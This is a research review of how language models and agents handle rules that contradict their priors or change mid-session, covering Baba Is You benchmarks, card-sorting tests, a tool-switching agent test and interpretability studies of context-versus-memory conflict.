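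The evidence is stronger that running a program and correcting it helps. TheoryCoder, an earlier system that Xu and colleagues adapted as a baseline, has GPT-4o write a transition program, execute it and revise it. With a single call to the model, it solved 24.4, 13.3 and 8.0 percent of the three tiers. With the full loop it solved 62.2, 53.3 and 52.0 percent, so it solved only four fewer levels under contradictory rules than the 28 it solved under familiar ones. This result is more striking because GPT-4o is much older than Gemini 3 Pro. A model that can check its theory of the game against what happens seems able to recover from many wrong assumptions, whatever their origin.

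### Failures that nobody sorted

BabaBench records whether a list of moves wins the level. Xu and colleagues don't separate reversions to a prior from other errors, so their scores can't show how often a model reverted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 19 of the 45 familiar levels, where no prior conflicted with the rules. If the contradictory (tier 2) levels were otherwise equally difficult, it would have failed about 19 of those even without the contradiction. It failed 39, so roughly half of its tier 2 failures could be unrelated to the contradictory rules. The other half coincide with those rules, but some may have occurred because the rules made the puzzles harder, not because the model reverted to its priors.

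Ordinary failures are probably more common in tier 3, because pushing blocks is hard for language models. *Orak* (2025), a video game benchmark, includes the first level of Baba Is You. The models sometimes produced a sensible plan, such as forming FLAG IS WIN at particular coordinates, but failed because they hadn't worked out how the blocks would move. Such a run would count as a failure in tier 3 even if the model accepted the new rule.

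The same study found that models without special training in reasoning typically broke the rule WALL IS STOP, apparently by accident, and achieved nothing else. A model can therefore change a familiar rule without understanding that it has done so, which makes partial progress in a level weak evidence that it has overcome a prior.

The o1-preview transcripts mentioned earlier, in which the model states the right rule but still ends with a STOP action, come closest to showing reversion directly. The only available moves were the four directions, so someone had to interpret the final move to label it STOP. OpenAI also hid o1-preview's raw reasoning, so the text that Xu and colleagues read can't have been the model's full reasoning. The transcripts show that the error can happen, but without a count of such cases, they provide little evidence of how much of the drop from 57.8 to 11.1 percent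 it explains.

### Newer models on the original game

The models in BabaBench date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones play Baba Is You far better. In *Baba is Eval* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the introductory level. For *Baba is Agent*, meffmadd ran newer models once on each of the first stage's eight levels in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 solved seven and Claude Opus 4.7 solved five. Later that year, Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that those two models could solve almost every level in the first two stages, though more slowly than people.

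Quesma (2026) reran its tests in August and also found large gains for Grok, DeepSeek and Google's smaller Flash models. In a further round, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each solved every first-stage level in at least one of three attempts.

Solutions to the original levels are public, so a model could have memorised them. Quesma checked for this in August and found no sign of it. A more important difference from BabaBench is that these models saw the results of their moves and corrected their plans as they played. Their success shows that current models can rewrite rules and use the results, at least when they get feedback.

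The original levels also weren't designed to separate contradictory rules from familiar ones. The last level in meffmadd's test comes close to the wall example. Its walls seem to enclose an area, but no rule applies to them, so Baba can walk through. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it, while GPT-5.5 gave up and the other models ran out of time or output. meffmadd describes the level as demanding because the player also has to move word blocks out of a maze of grass with very precise positioning. The failures therefore may not come from expectations about walls. None of these tests used BabaBench's contradictory tier, so it is still unknown how far its gap has closed.

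### Games that hide the contradictory rule

Two studies from October 2026 offer independent evidence, but in these the agent has to discover the rule for itself. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an altered version of MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms, doors and keys. The agent had to get through a locked red door and pick up a box in the next room. The red key was a decoy. A blue key opened the door in the first 20 games and a green key in the next 20, and nobody told the agent about the switch.

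Two versions added further surprises. In one, the agent could lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. In the other, using the key only unlocked the door, and the agent had to put the key down and operate the door again to open it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that relied on its pretrained expectations solved none of the 120 games in the first version and one of 120 in the second. It solved about half in a milder version.

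The milder version suggests that the agent failed the other versions because of extra conditions that hardly anyone would guess, although the results look like extreme prior-reversion. That version had the same decoy key and the same silent switch, yet the agent solved 48 percent of games before the switch and 50 percent after it, presumably because it often tried another key when the red one failed. An agent that never thinks of shutting the door before lifting a box may just lack a reason to try it, rather than hold a belief that contradicts the rule.

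The study's own system, EvoBelief, keeps the same language model and adds a record of tested beliefs. When a result surprises the agent, the system forms a hypothesis with a condition, an action and an expected result, then looks for further evidence or runs an experiment. A hypothesis can guide later plans only after it has held up in separate tests, and counterexamples can still remove it. With EvoBelief, the agent solved between 62 and 95 percent of games across the three versions, before and after the switch. Removing either the experiments or the learned rules reduced success to the level of the agent that relied on its prior. An agent that can test its expectations can therefore stop acting on wrong ones without any change to its weights.

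*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules that are either new or counterintuitive. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times and can carry what they learn from one round to the next. The scores below are percentages of a reference score for each game, usually the best possible score.

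| Player | Best round | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Best human player of each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Average human player | 43.6 | 31.2 |

The strongest agents did much better than the average student participant, and Opus 5.5 was more consistent than even the best players. It improved by an average of 23 points between its early and late rounds. In SynergyCorp, where the player has to find out which actions please each boss, it gained 41.5 points. Any expectations it started with about offices didn't prevent it from learning.

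Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for new rules and counterintuitive ones, so the benchmark can't show whether a conflicting prior slows learning. The errors they describe in the agents' logs mostly have other causes, though in a table of scores they could look like the effect of stubborn priors. GPT-5 Mini kept serving a king the first dish on the menu, a habit from earlier rounds, even though the king had rejected dishes in that position. In another game, Opus 5 knew which guests couldn't share neighbouring rooms but filled the rooms without planning ahead, leaving nowhere safe for the last guest. After a single combination of gems failed, one agent hastily wrote itself an instruction never to try others like it.

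### Unfamiliar rules are a different problem

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games without instructions, show how quickly models have improved at working out rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1 percent. The record was 7.8 percent, according to The Decoder, until July, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 percent for that model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup in November. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

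This rise doesn't show that models have become better at overriding priors. The player has to discover the unfamiliar rules of these games, whereas a contradictory rule also requires the player to stop acting on an existing expectation. Like the nonsense word DAX in the wall example, an unnamed coloured square has no familiar name to suggest how it behaves. A model could become very good at learning what DAX does and still walk around a wall that it knows to be passable. Conversely, an agent that accepts any rule in its prompt may be poor at discovering rules by experiment.

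Models can also form false expectations in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that win an early level without understanding why and carry the misconception into the next one. Opus 4.7 was especially prone to settling on a false pattern and acting on it with confidence. To an observer, this looks much like reverting to a prior, but the model formed the false belief earlier in the same game.

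## Tests in which the working rule changes partway through a session

An agent that follows an unfamiliar rule from the first line of its prompt may still get stuck when a rule it has been using stops working. Much of the evidence comes from versions of the Wisconsin card sorting test, which dates from the 1940s and hides the rule change from the player.

### How card sorting works

The player sees four option cards. In one text version for language models, these show one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. The player then gets another card, such as three red triangles, and matches it to one of the four. The correct match is the red circle if the hidden rule is colour, the green triangles if it is shape, and the blue crosses if it is number. The yellow stars have nothing in common with this card.

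The only feedback is whether each match was correct. After a run of correct matches, often ten, the experimenter changes the rule.

A perseverative error is a wrong match that follows the previous rule. If shape has just replaced colour, matching the three red triangles to the red circle is perseverative, while matching them to the blue crosses or the yellow stars is an error of another kind. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, write the count as

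*PE = Σ I(rᵢ = r_prev and rᵢ ≠ r_current)*

Here *rᵢ* is the rule that the player's choice follows on card *i*, and *I* equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

Even a perfect player makes some errors when the rule changes, because the first sign of the change is a failed match. Two possible rules then remain, and the player tries the wrong one half the time. A perfect player therefore makes, on average, about one perseverative error and half an error of another kind per change (ignoring cards that match on two features at once).

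### Four studies with conflicting results

Language models look rigid in some versions of this test and better than people in others. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that six models scored far below human accuracy. Hao and colleagues found that three models could match people, and *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that four out of five did better than people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that some of its ten models reached the human level and others failed badly.

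The table shows results for cards described in text.

| Study | Models | Reasoning before the answer | Hints about the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, two sizes of each | not allowed | one of three wordings warns that it may change | 27 to 44% correct (people about 77%) |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | tested with and without | it depends on one feature, never a combination | 0.3 to 0.5 rules completed without reasoning, 4.6 to 5.0 with it (people 4.7) |
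| Li and colleagues | the same three, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | a brief reason required | it changes periodically | four models above people, DeepSeek-R1 level with them |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | ten reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | yes | an error may mean that it has changed | efficiency scores from 0.23 to 0.85 (people 0.82) |

Whether the models reasoned before answering explains most of the conflict between results. Hao and colleagues tested each model both with and without step-by-step reasoning, using ten sessions of 64 cards in each condition and changing the rule after ten correct matches in a row. The models hardly ever completed a second rule when they had to answer at once, but completed nearly five rules when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. The cards and feedback worked the same way in both conditions.

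The models that answered without reasoning first perseverated far more than their averages suggest, because those averages include sessions in which the rule never changed. GPT-4o averaged 11.6 perseverative errors and 28.7 other errors per session, which looks more like confusion than rigidity. But the reported mean and spread imply that it completed a rule, and so faced a rule change, in only three of its ten sessions. All its perseverative errors must come from those three, at about 39 in each, out of roughly 52 cards left after the change. The same calculation gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 32 in each of five sessions and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 25 in each of four. Once these models had found a rule, they mostly kept using it to the end of the session, even after it changed.

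De Langis and colleagues deliberately did not let the models reason, because people take about a second per card and the researchers wanted to compare automatic responses. This makes sense for comparing models with people, but agents usually reason before they act, so the scores probably overstate how rigid agents are.

The models in that study sorted 102 cards in one long chat, and the rule changed every 10 to 15 cards regardless of how well they were doing. They followed the previous rule on 31 to 50 percent of cards, and their accuracy did not improve the longer a new rule was in force. The best model sorted 44 percent of the cards correctly. Always sorting by the same feature would get about a third right, because each feature was the rule in two of the six blocks.

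The prompts probably lowered these scores further. Only one of the three wordings includes an explicit warning that the rule may change, although all three include an instruction to try something else after an error. The original wording also contains a faulty example, which matches two yellow triangles to four green triangles and gives the rule as count instead of shape. A model that learned from this example would confuse these two of the three rules.

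Hao and colleagues removed a one-sentence hint that ruled out combinations of features. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the number of completed rules fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o. It hardly changed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the hint, a model may start looking for complicated rules that don't exist, which is a different problem from continuing to follow an old rule.

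### History and the comparison with people

In all four studies, the model could read its earlier choices and the feedback on them, so forgetting can't explain the low scores. But this record may explain part of the models' advantage over people. Before every choice, Li and colleagues showed the model all its previous cards, choices, stated reasons and results. Their 120 human participants made each choice on one page and saw the result on another, and Li and colleagues don't describe giving them such a record.

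Haznitrama and colleagues tested the effect of a record on 11 people. They scored each completed rule by dividing five, the number of consecutive correct matches required, by the number of cards the player took. The average score across text and image versions rose from 0.782 without a record to 0.838 with one. On the easier text version, people with the record scored 0.859, slightly above GPT-5's 0.848.

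Li and colleagues also report that every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas people did the opposite. The models had a higher proportion of perseverative errors at least partly because they made so few careless ones, so the proportion alone doesn't show that they were more rigid. Even perfect play produces about two perseverative errors for every error of another kind, since the first failure after each change is unavoidable.

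In the study by Hao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 perseverative errors per session when it reasoned about text cards, which is close to the minimum for the same reason. It completed five rules, so it faced five changes and could hardly have made fewer than five of these errors.

### Reasoning is not always enough

Haznitrama and colleagues measured how often the model chose a rule that feedback since the last change had already shown to be wrong, as a share of the turns on which it could make that mistake. This measure leaves out the unavoidable error. On the easier text version, GPT-5 never made this mistake. Qwen3-VL-235B, which also reasoned before answering, made it on 73 percent of those turns and scored only 0.23 overall.

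GLM 4.5V scored 0.773 with three possible rules, close to the human average, but 0.309 when background colour was added as a fourth. It still found its first rule within about seven cards and never dropped a rule after three correct matches in a row. But it had trouble replacing a rule, and on 68 percent of the relevant turns it went back to one that feedback had ruled out.

A model that misreads the cards can also look inflexible, because it draws the wrong conclusion about the rule from the feedback. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.841 with text and 0.107 with images on the same sorting task. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always counted six cards in a picture of five.

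The models may also have known the test from their training data. To check, Hao and colleagues rewrote it as a survey of alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The models again did well with step-by-step reasoning and poorly without it, so memory of the original test is unlikely to explain their success.

### Tools that silently stop working

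*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) puts the hidden rule change into the kind of work that agents do. The agent receives scheduling requests, such as finding a 75-minute slot for two colleagues and drafting an email about it. It has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. All 15 tools take the same inputs and return the same kind of result, differing only in name and description. Only one group works at any given time, and calls to the other two return a bare failure message.

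A full session lasts 90 turns, with one request per turn. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye saved each session after turn 40 and continued it in three ways. In one branch A starts working again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third, the control, B keeps working. Because all three branches share the first 40 turns, the control shows how the agent would have behaved without a change after turn 40.

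After turn 65, each of the two branches with a change splits into three again. These six branches and the three from turn 40 give nine endpoints per run. Ye did 16 runs with each of four models in Hermes Agent, an open-source program that connects a model to tools and runs it in a loop. The agent's full history stayed in its context.

The accuracy measure, Φ, starts from the share of lookup calls that go to the working group. Each *s* below is that share between one change and the next, and Φ multiplies the shares:

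*Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K*

An agent that sends 80 percent of its calls to B after the first change and 50 percent to C after the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. An agent that calls one tool from every group on every turn scores ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.11, or 0.04 after a third change, even though one of its calls always reaches a working tool. A low Φ can therefore come from using broken tools or from using working and broken tools together. Φ also tends to fall as the number of changes grows, so only scores taken after the same number of changes are comparable.

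For this reason, Ye also recorded the turns when the agent missed the working group altogether and the tasks it completed. To complete a task, the agent had to call a working lookup tool and the necessary supporting tools without taking forbidden actions such as sending the email. The table gives the results after turn 40, when C took over, with the control branch for comparison.

| Model | Φ | Turns that missed the working group | Missed turns in the control | Tasks completed |
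|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.14 | 13% | 2% | 87% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 34% | 6% | 66% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.06 | 39% | 0% | 60% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.15 | 57% | 19% | 39% |

gpt-5.5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite have almost the same Φ, but gpt-5.5 completed more than twice as many tasks. It called tools from all three groups on about half the turns, so it usually reached C. gemini-3.5-flash-lite missed C on 57 percent of turns. Its 19 percent in the control means that some of those misses would probably have happened without a change.

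Calling every group is wasteful and could be slow or expensive with real services, but it protects the agent against changes it can't see. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six further runs, also called several groups when C took over, and completed 99 percent of its tasks.

### Was it perseveration?

An agent that keeps calling broken tools is perseverating in the strict sense only if it had settled on the tools that worked before. Ye therefore checked whether at least 80 percent of the agent's calls went to B in the five turns before C replaced it. deepseek-v4-pro met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and gemini-3.5-flash-lite in 10. When they missed C in those runs, deepseek-v4-pro went back to B 100 percent of the time and gemini-3.5-flash-lite 93 percent, which is the same error as sorting cards by the old rule.

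mimo-v2.5 met the standard in only two runs. In one of the others, it had been using a mixture of A and B, although A had stopped working 25 turns earlier. When C took over, it doubled its calls to A and B, never tried a tool from C, and drafted an email reporting that no time was available. It had noticed that individual tools were failing, but it didn't look beyond the ones it knew.

One deepseek-v4-pro run failed in a different way. The agent adopted A at the start and ignored both later changes. On the first turn after the change to C, it tried two tools from A and noted, "All failed." It then took a possible time from a time-zone tool, drafted the email and finished. It behaved the same way for the rest of that branch.

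Models generally did better when A returned than when C took over. gemini-3.5-flash-lite completed 74 percent of tasks when A returned and 39 percent when C took over, and mimo-v2.5 completed 99 and 60 percent. Going back to a familiar tool seems easier than trying one that has never worked. Some of the apparent rigidity in these results may therefore come from too little exploration.

Ye repeated the sequence A, B, C, A with a clearer error message, which said that the tool was temporarily unavailable. This made little difference to Φ, which went from 0.06 to 0.05 for gpt-5.5 and from 0.36 to 0.34 for deepseek-v4-pro, though only four or five runs per model used the new message. gpt-5.5 did call all three groups less often. The same broad patterns appeared in a small repeat with a different agent program, so they don't seem to depend on Hermes.

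### Telling the agent to switch

Ye then added an instruction to the prompt to keep using the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The table compares 16 runs without the instruction to eight runs with it. Φ is an average over all nine endpoints, and the last two columns cover the periods when C was the working group.

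| Model | Φ without | Φ with | Missed C, without | Missed C, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The rise in gpt-5.5's score overstates how much better it adapted, because the instruction forbade mixing groups, which was the main reason its Φ had been low. Its missed turns fell from 18 percent to zero, a real but smaller improvement. deepseek-v4-pro improved more on this measure because it had been missing C twice as often.

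With the instruction, deepseek-v4-pro tried one tool each from B, A and C, in that order, in the first turn after the change. It used only C in later turns. A clearer error message had barely helped, so without the instruction the model probably detected the failure but did not keep looking for a tool that worked.

The other two models received the same instruction and hardly improved. They rank lower on a general index of AI capability, and Ye suggests that more capable models respond better to this kind of prompt. Four models are too few to establish that. Ye also suggests training models that don't respond to the prompt, but didn't test this.

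Subtler differences in wording also changed behaviour. In two other sets of tools, for monitoring software and for cloud storage, Ye described the groups either as competing providers or as complementary parts of one service. The competing description led agents to use fewer groups in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. With the storage tools, gpt-5.5 went from calling all five groups on each turn to calling about one, and its Φ rose from 0.00 to 0.28. gemini-3.5-flash-lite also called fewer groups but often settled on one that didn't work, so its Φ reached only 0.04.

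The card-sorting prompts contain similar advice. Li and colleagues told models to adjust their rule after errors, and Haznitrama and colleagues told theirs that an error might mean the rule had changed. Neither study reports a version that removes only this advice, so how much it contributed to the good results is unknown.

### Combining a strong prior with a change of rule

These experiments mainly measure perseveration, because pretraining gives a model little reason to expect that cards should be grouped by colour rather than shape, or that one neutrally named calendar tool will work and another won't. Ye checked this for gpt-5.5 by changing which tools were in groups A, B and C. The group that had never worked before received the smallest share of calls, whichever tools it contained.

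When a tool breaks partway through a session, the model has no strong prior to revert to, as in the earlier example where DAX IS STOP becomes DAX IS PASS. A model could therefore keep calling the broken tool for 50 turns, yet easily accept LAVA IS SAFE, which does contradict a strong prior.

Some other tests do change rules that have familiar associations. BabaBench's third tier does, but it records only whether the plan wins the level. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against habits models acquire in training, includes a category in which an instruction changes partway through a conversation. The model can read the new instruction, so it doesn't have to discover the change. But if the earlier instruction was also the conventional one, a model that keeps following it may be perseverating or falling back on its training.

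A test needs at least three possible actions to distinguish prior-reversion from perseveration, so that the prior, the previous rule and the current rule each favour a different action. Suppose an agent has to open a chest and can use a key, a feather or a hammer. Only the feather works for the first 15 turns, and only the hammer works after that. After the change, an agent that picks the key is acting on its prior, and one that picks the feather is perseverating.

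Even then, an agent might try the key just because it is exploring. A second version should use the same schedule but give the objects nonsense names. If the agent chooses the key on 30 percent of turns after the change, and chooses its nonsense-named counterpart on 10 percent, the familiar name accounts for the other 20 points. A control branch in which the feather keeps working would show how often the agent returns to the key when the rule doesn't change.

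The tester should also tell the agent about the change in half of the runs. An agent that picks the hammer only when told about the change has trouble discovering the new rule. If an agent still picks the key after reading that only the hammer works, it has reverted to its prior.

EvoBelief's locked-door task already has most of these elements. The door is red and there is a decoy red key, but the key that opens it is blue at first and later green, and the agent isn't told about the change. Counting the agent's key choices after the switch could show which wrong key it tried, which success rates can't.

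## Measurements inside the model when context and prior conflict

A model's moves alone can't show whether it has suppressed a prior or given the stated rule more weight. Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that training on paired rules makes their model attend to the rule text, "thereby embedding the inhibitory control directly into the model weights". Their evidence is that the model trained this way won more levels, which would also happen if it had simply become better at writing transition programs.

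No published study appears to have examined the internals of LCV. Researchers have examined the internals of other language models given prompts that contradict a stored fact, and their results give some idea of what paired training could change.

### How researchers look inside a model

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it:

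*xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ*

Here *xˡ* is the residual stream after layer *l*. The layer's attention heads produce *aˡ*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Its feed-forward block produces *mˡ*, working on one token at a time, and seems to store many facts. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Because the residual stream is a sum of these contributions, researchers can estimate how much a single head raises or lowers a particular word's logit.

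Researchers can use activation patching to find out whether a component affects the answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) uses a prompt that states that the capital of France is London, adds "Ignore the context" and asks for the capital of France, so the right answer is Paris. A second, otherwise identical prompt replaces that instruction with one to listen only to the context, which makes London the right answer.

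The researchers run the first prompt and save the output of the attention heads in some layers. They then run the second prompt, replacing the same heads' output with the saved output. If the answer changes from London to Paris, those heads' output helps determine which of the two sources the model uses. Repeating the swap at other layers shows where this selection happens.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) used probes and found a signal in the middle layers that distinguishes prompts where context and prior conflict from prompts where they don't. Probes show that this information is present, but the model may not use it.

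### Heads that favour one answer

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) gave models false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Pythia 1.4B gave the false capital from the prompt 26 percent of the time and the stored one 43 percent. It was more likely to give the stored capital when the country appeared often in its pretraining text. Larger models gave the stored capital more often, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

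The researchers then looked for heads that pushed consistently towards one answer. When they multiplied the output of one "memory head" by −0.7, the model gave the capital from the prompt 86.2 percent of the time and the stored one only 4 percent. The negative multiplier reversed the head's output rather than just weakening it, so the result does not show suppression of a prior alone. The change also affected prompts where the model had previously given neither answer. These account for at least 17 of the 86.2 points, because switching every stored answer to the one in the prompt would have brought the total to only 69 percent.

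The head promotes geographical words in general. With the same settings on facts from other fields, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones. Reversing this head therefore isn't a general way to make a model follow its context.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found suppression in the other direction. It used 10,000 facts in prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) continued with the false answer 96 percent of the time. Two attention heads worked strongly against this answer. They read it from the prompt and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of the true answer. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five increased the share of true answers from 4 to 50 percent.

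In that experiment, the model outputs the stored fact because it suppresses the answer in the context. If something similar happens in Baba Is You, an agent might take the detour because some of its attention heads lower the score of the move that the rule requires. Training would then need to weaken a suppressive mechanism, not add one as the term "inhibitory control" suggests.

Even so, these heads may have little to do with truth. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, changed the first sentence of each prompt so that it stated the true fact. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should then have had little effect. But when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by ten, the share of true answers fell below 70 percent. The heads seem to suppress repetition of a word from the context, whether or not the word is correct.

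About 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts also contained the true answer in the subject's name, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71 percent of the time on those prompts and 23 percent on the rest. Much of what looked like recall from memory was probably copying from the subject's name.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another flaw. Even without the false statement, GPT-2's first choice was the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so it had no clear stored answer to revert to on nearly half of them. The main GPT-2 and Pythia results held up without those prompts, but a similar intervention on the newer Llama 3.1 8B raised true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Rewording the repeated sentence as a question raised GPT-2's true answers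 from about 5 to 50 percent without any change inside the model.

Later work also casts doubt on the idea that each head serves only memory or only context. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports that the most influential heads contribute to both at the same time. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which reviews this work, heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effects of changing several heads don't add up. Finding a "wall head" in one level of BabaBench would therefore be weak evidence that the same head plays that role in the next level.

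### A direction that selects the source

Minder and colleagues looked for the mechanism that chooses between context and prior, rather than the heads that carry each answer. They used ordinary next-word prediction to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples in which a false passage and a question appeared with opposite instructions, as in the example about France. In testing, the model got credit only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

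Patching attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the model's answer between the one given in the context and the one from its prior. When patching switched the model to the context, the context's answer became likely only after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and the later ones seem to retrieve the answer.

The researchers then found a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that encodes this choice. A direction here is a fixed pattern of numbers, *u*, scaled to length one. They removed whatever the residual stream *h* contained along that direction and put in a chosen amount, *c*:

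*h_new = (I − uuᵀ)h + cu*

Setting *c* to 6 made the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 made it follow its stored knowledge. With no instruction in the prompt, the steered model answered correctly in both settings for 83 percent of examples, compared with 95 percent for the unaltered model with written instructions. The same direction reached 73 percent in the instruction-trained model before fine-tuning on this task. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B have similar directions of their own.

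So the fine-tuning probably taught the model to use a switch it already had. Paired training on game rules might do the same, which would help explain how roughly 600 pairs could affect LCV broadly. But Minder and colleagues trained their model to ignore the context half the time, so it needed a working switch. Xu and colleagues' pairs always require following the rule on the board, so LCV could do equally well with such a switch fixed in one position.

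The direction can't show whether the model suppresses its prior, because any move along it towards the context is also a move away from stored knowledge. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) argues that one direction can't represent the varied ways these two sources interact, and gives each source its own direction. With two directions, researchers could in principle see one signal weaken while the other stays the same.

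### What happens to the losing answer

In *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a probe that can search a model's internal states for any name the researchers specify. They found that conflicting knowledge remains present across layers, which suggests that a model can follow its context without erasing the stored answer. Information on which the context and memory agree builds up, and the amount that builds up determines how strongly it affects the output. Separate sets of attention heads carry information from the context and from memory, and they compete for attention only within their own set.

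This result is more consistent with a stronger signal from the context than with erasure of the prior. But it doesn't rule out suppression, because a probe could also detect a weakened prior.

*CoRect* (2026) reports that when a model gave its stored answer instead of the one in the context, its early layers still reflected the context, and deeper feed-forward blocks then overwrote that information. Ortu and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention contributed more to the outcome than the feed-forward blocks did. The studies used different models and prompts, and both read intermediate layers by converting them into word scores, a method that can give misleading results in early layers.

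The best evidence that context can suppress a stored answer comes from models' behaviour. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fail to use knowledge they have even when the context is irrelevant. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) says that this happened in more than 60 percent of cases across the six models in that study. A passage about medieval poetry contains no competing answer to a question about who directed a film, so a stronger competing answer can't explain why a model fails to give the name it has stored. The model may instead be treating the passage as the only permitted source.

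*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyzes theoretically how one or two steps of fine-tuning change a model with one layer and two attention heads. The new weights increase attention to the relevant attributes in the context and reduce attention to the subjects. The model is tiny and its task involves no conflict between context and prior, so the result shows only that training can strengthen one signal and weaken another at the same time.

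### Telling suppression from a stronger rule

Raising the logit of the rule's move has the same effect on the odds between the two moves as lowering the logit of the prior's move by the same amount, but the effects on the other moves differ. In the earlier example of Baba beside the passable wall, suppose RIGHT (the rule's move) has a logit of 1, DOWN (the prior's move) has 2, and LEFT and UP have 0. The table shows the resulting probabilities in percent.

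| Change | RIGHT | DOWN | LEFT or UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 61 | 17 |
| Raise RIGHT by 2 | 68 | 25 | 7 |
| Lower DOWN by 2 | 48 | 17 | 35 |

After either change, RIGHT is 2.7 times as likely as DOWN, but suppression doubles the probability of an unrelated move. Dotsinski and colleagues found a similar effect when they strengthened the two suppressive heads in GPT-2 and also reworded the prompt as a question. The model almost never gave the false answer, but on more than 1,300 of 4,329 prompts it gave neither the false answer nor the true one.

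The two explanations also make different predictions about rules missing from the fine-tuning data. Suppose the training examples covered walls but not lava, and the researchers then tested the model on LAVA IS SAFE and on DAX IS PASS, which uses the nonsense word from the earlier example.

| What training changed | LAVA IS SAFE | DAX IS PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened the link between walls and blocking | no gain | no gain |
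| Weakened priors in general when a rule contradicts them | gain | no gain |
| Strengthened the influence of stated rules | gain | gain |

The DAX test can show improvement only if the model made some mistakes with DAX rules before training. A model that gives more weight to every stated rule might also follow outdated or irrelevant ones. Learning when to override stored knowledge is a separate problem, and *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models failed to learn this.

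Xu and colleagues tested LCV on new maps and on new combinations of words, such as WALL IS MELT. But they describe these as combinations of elements the model already knew, so success on them doesn't distinguish the second row from the third.

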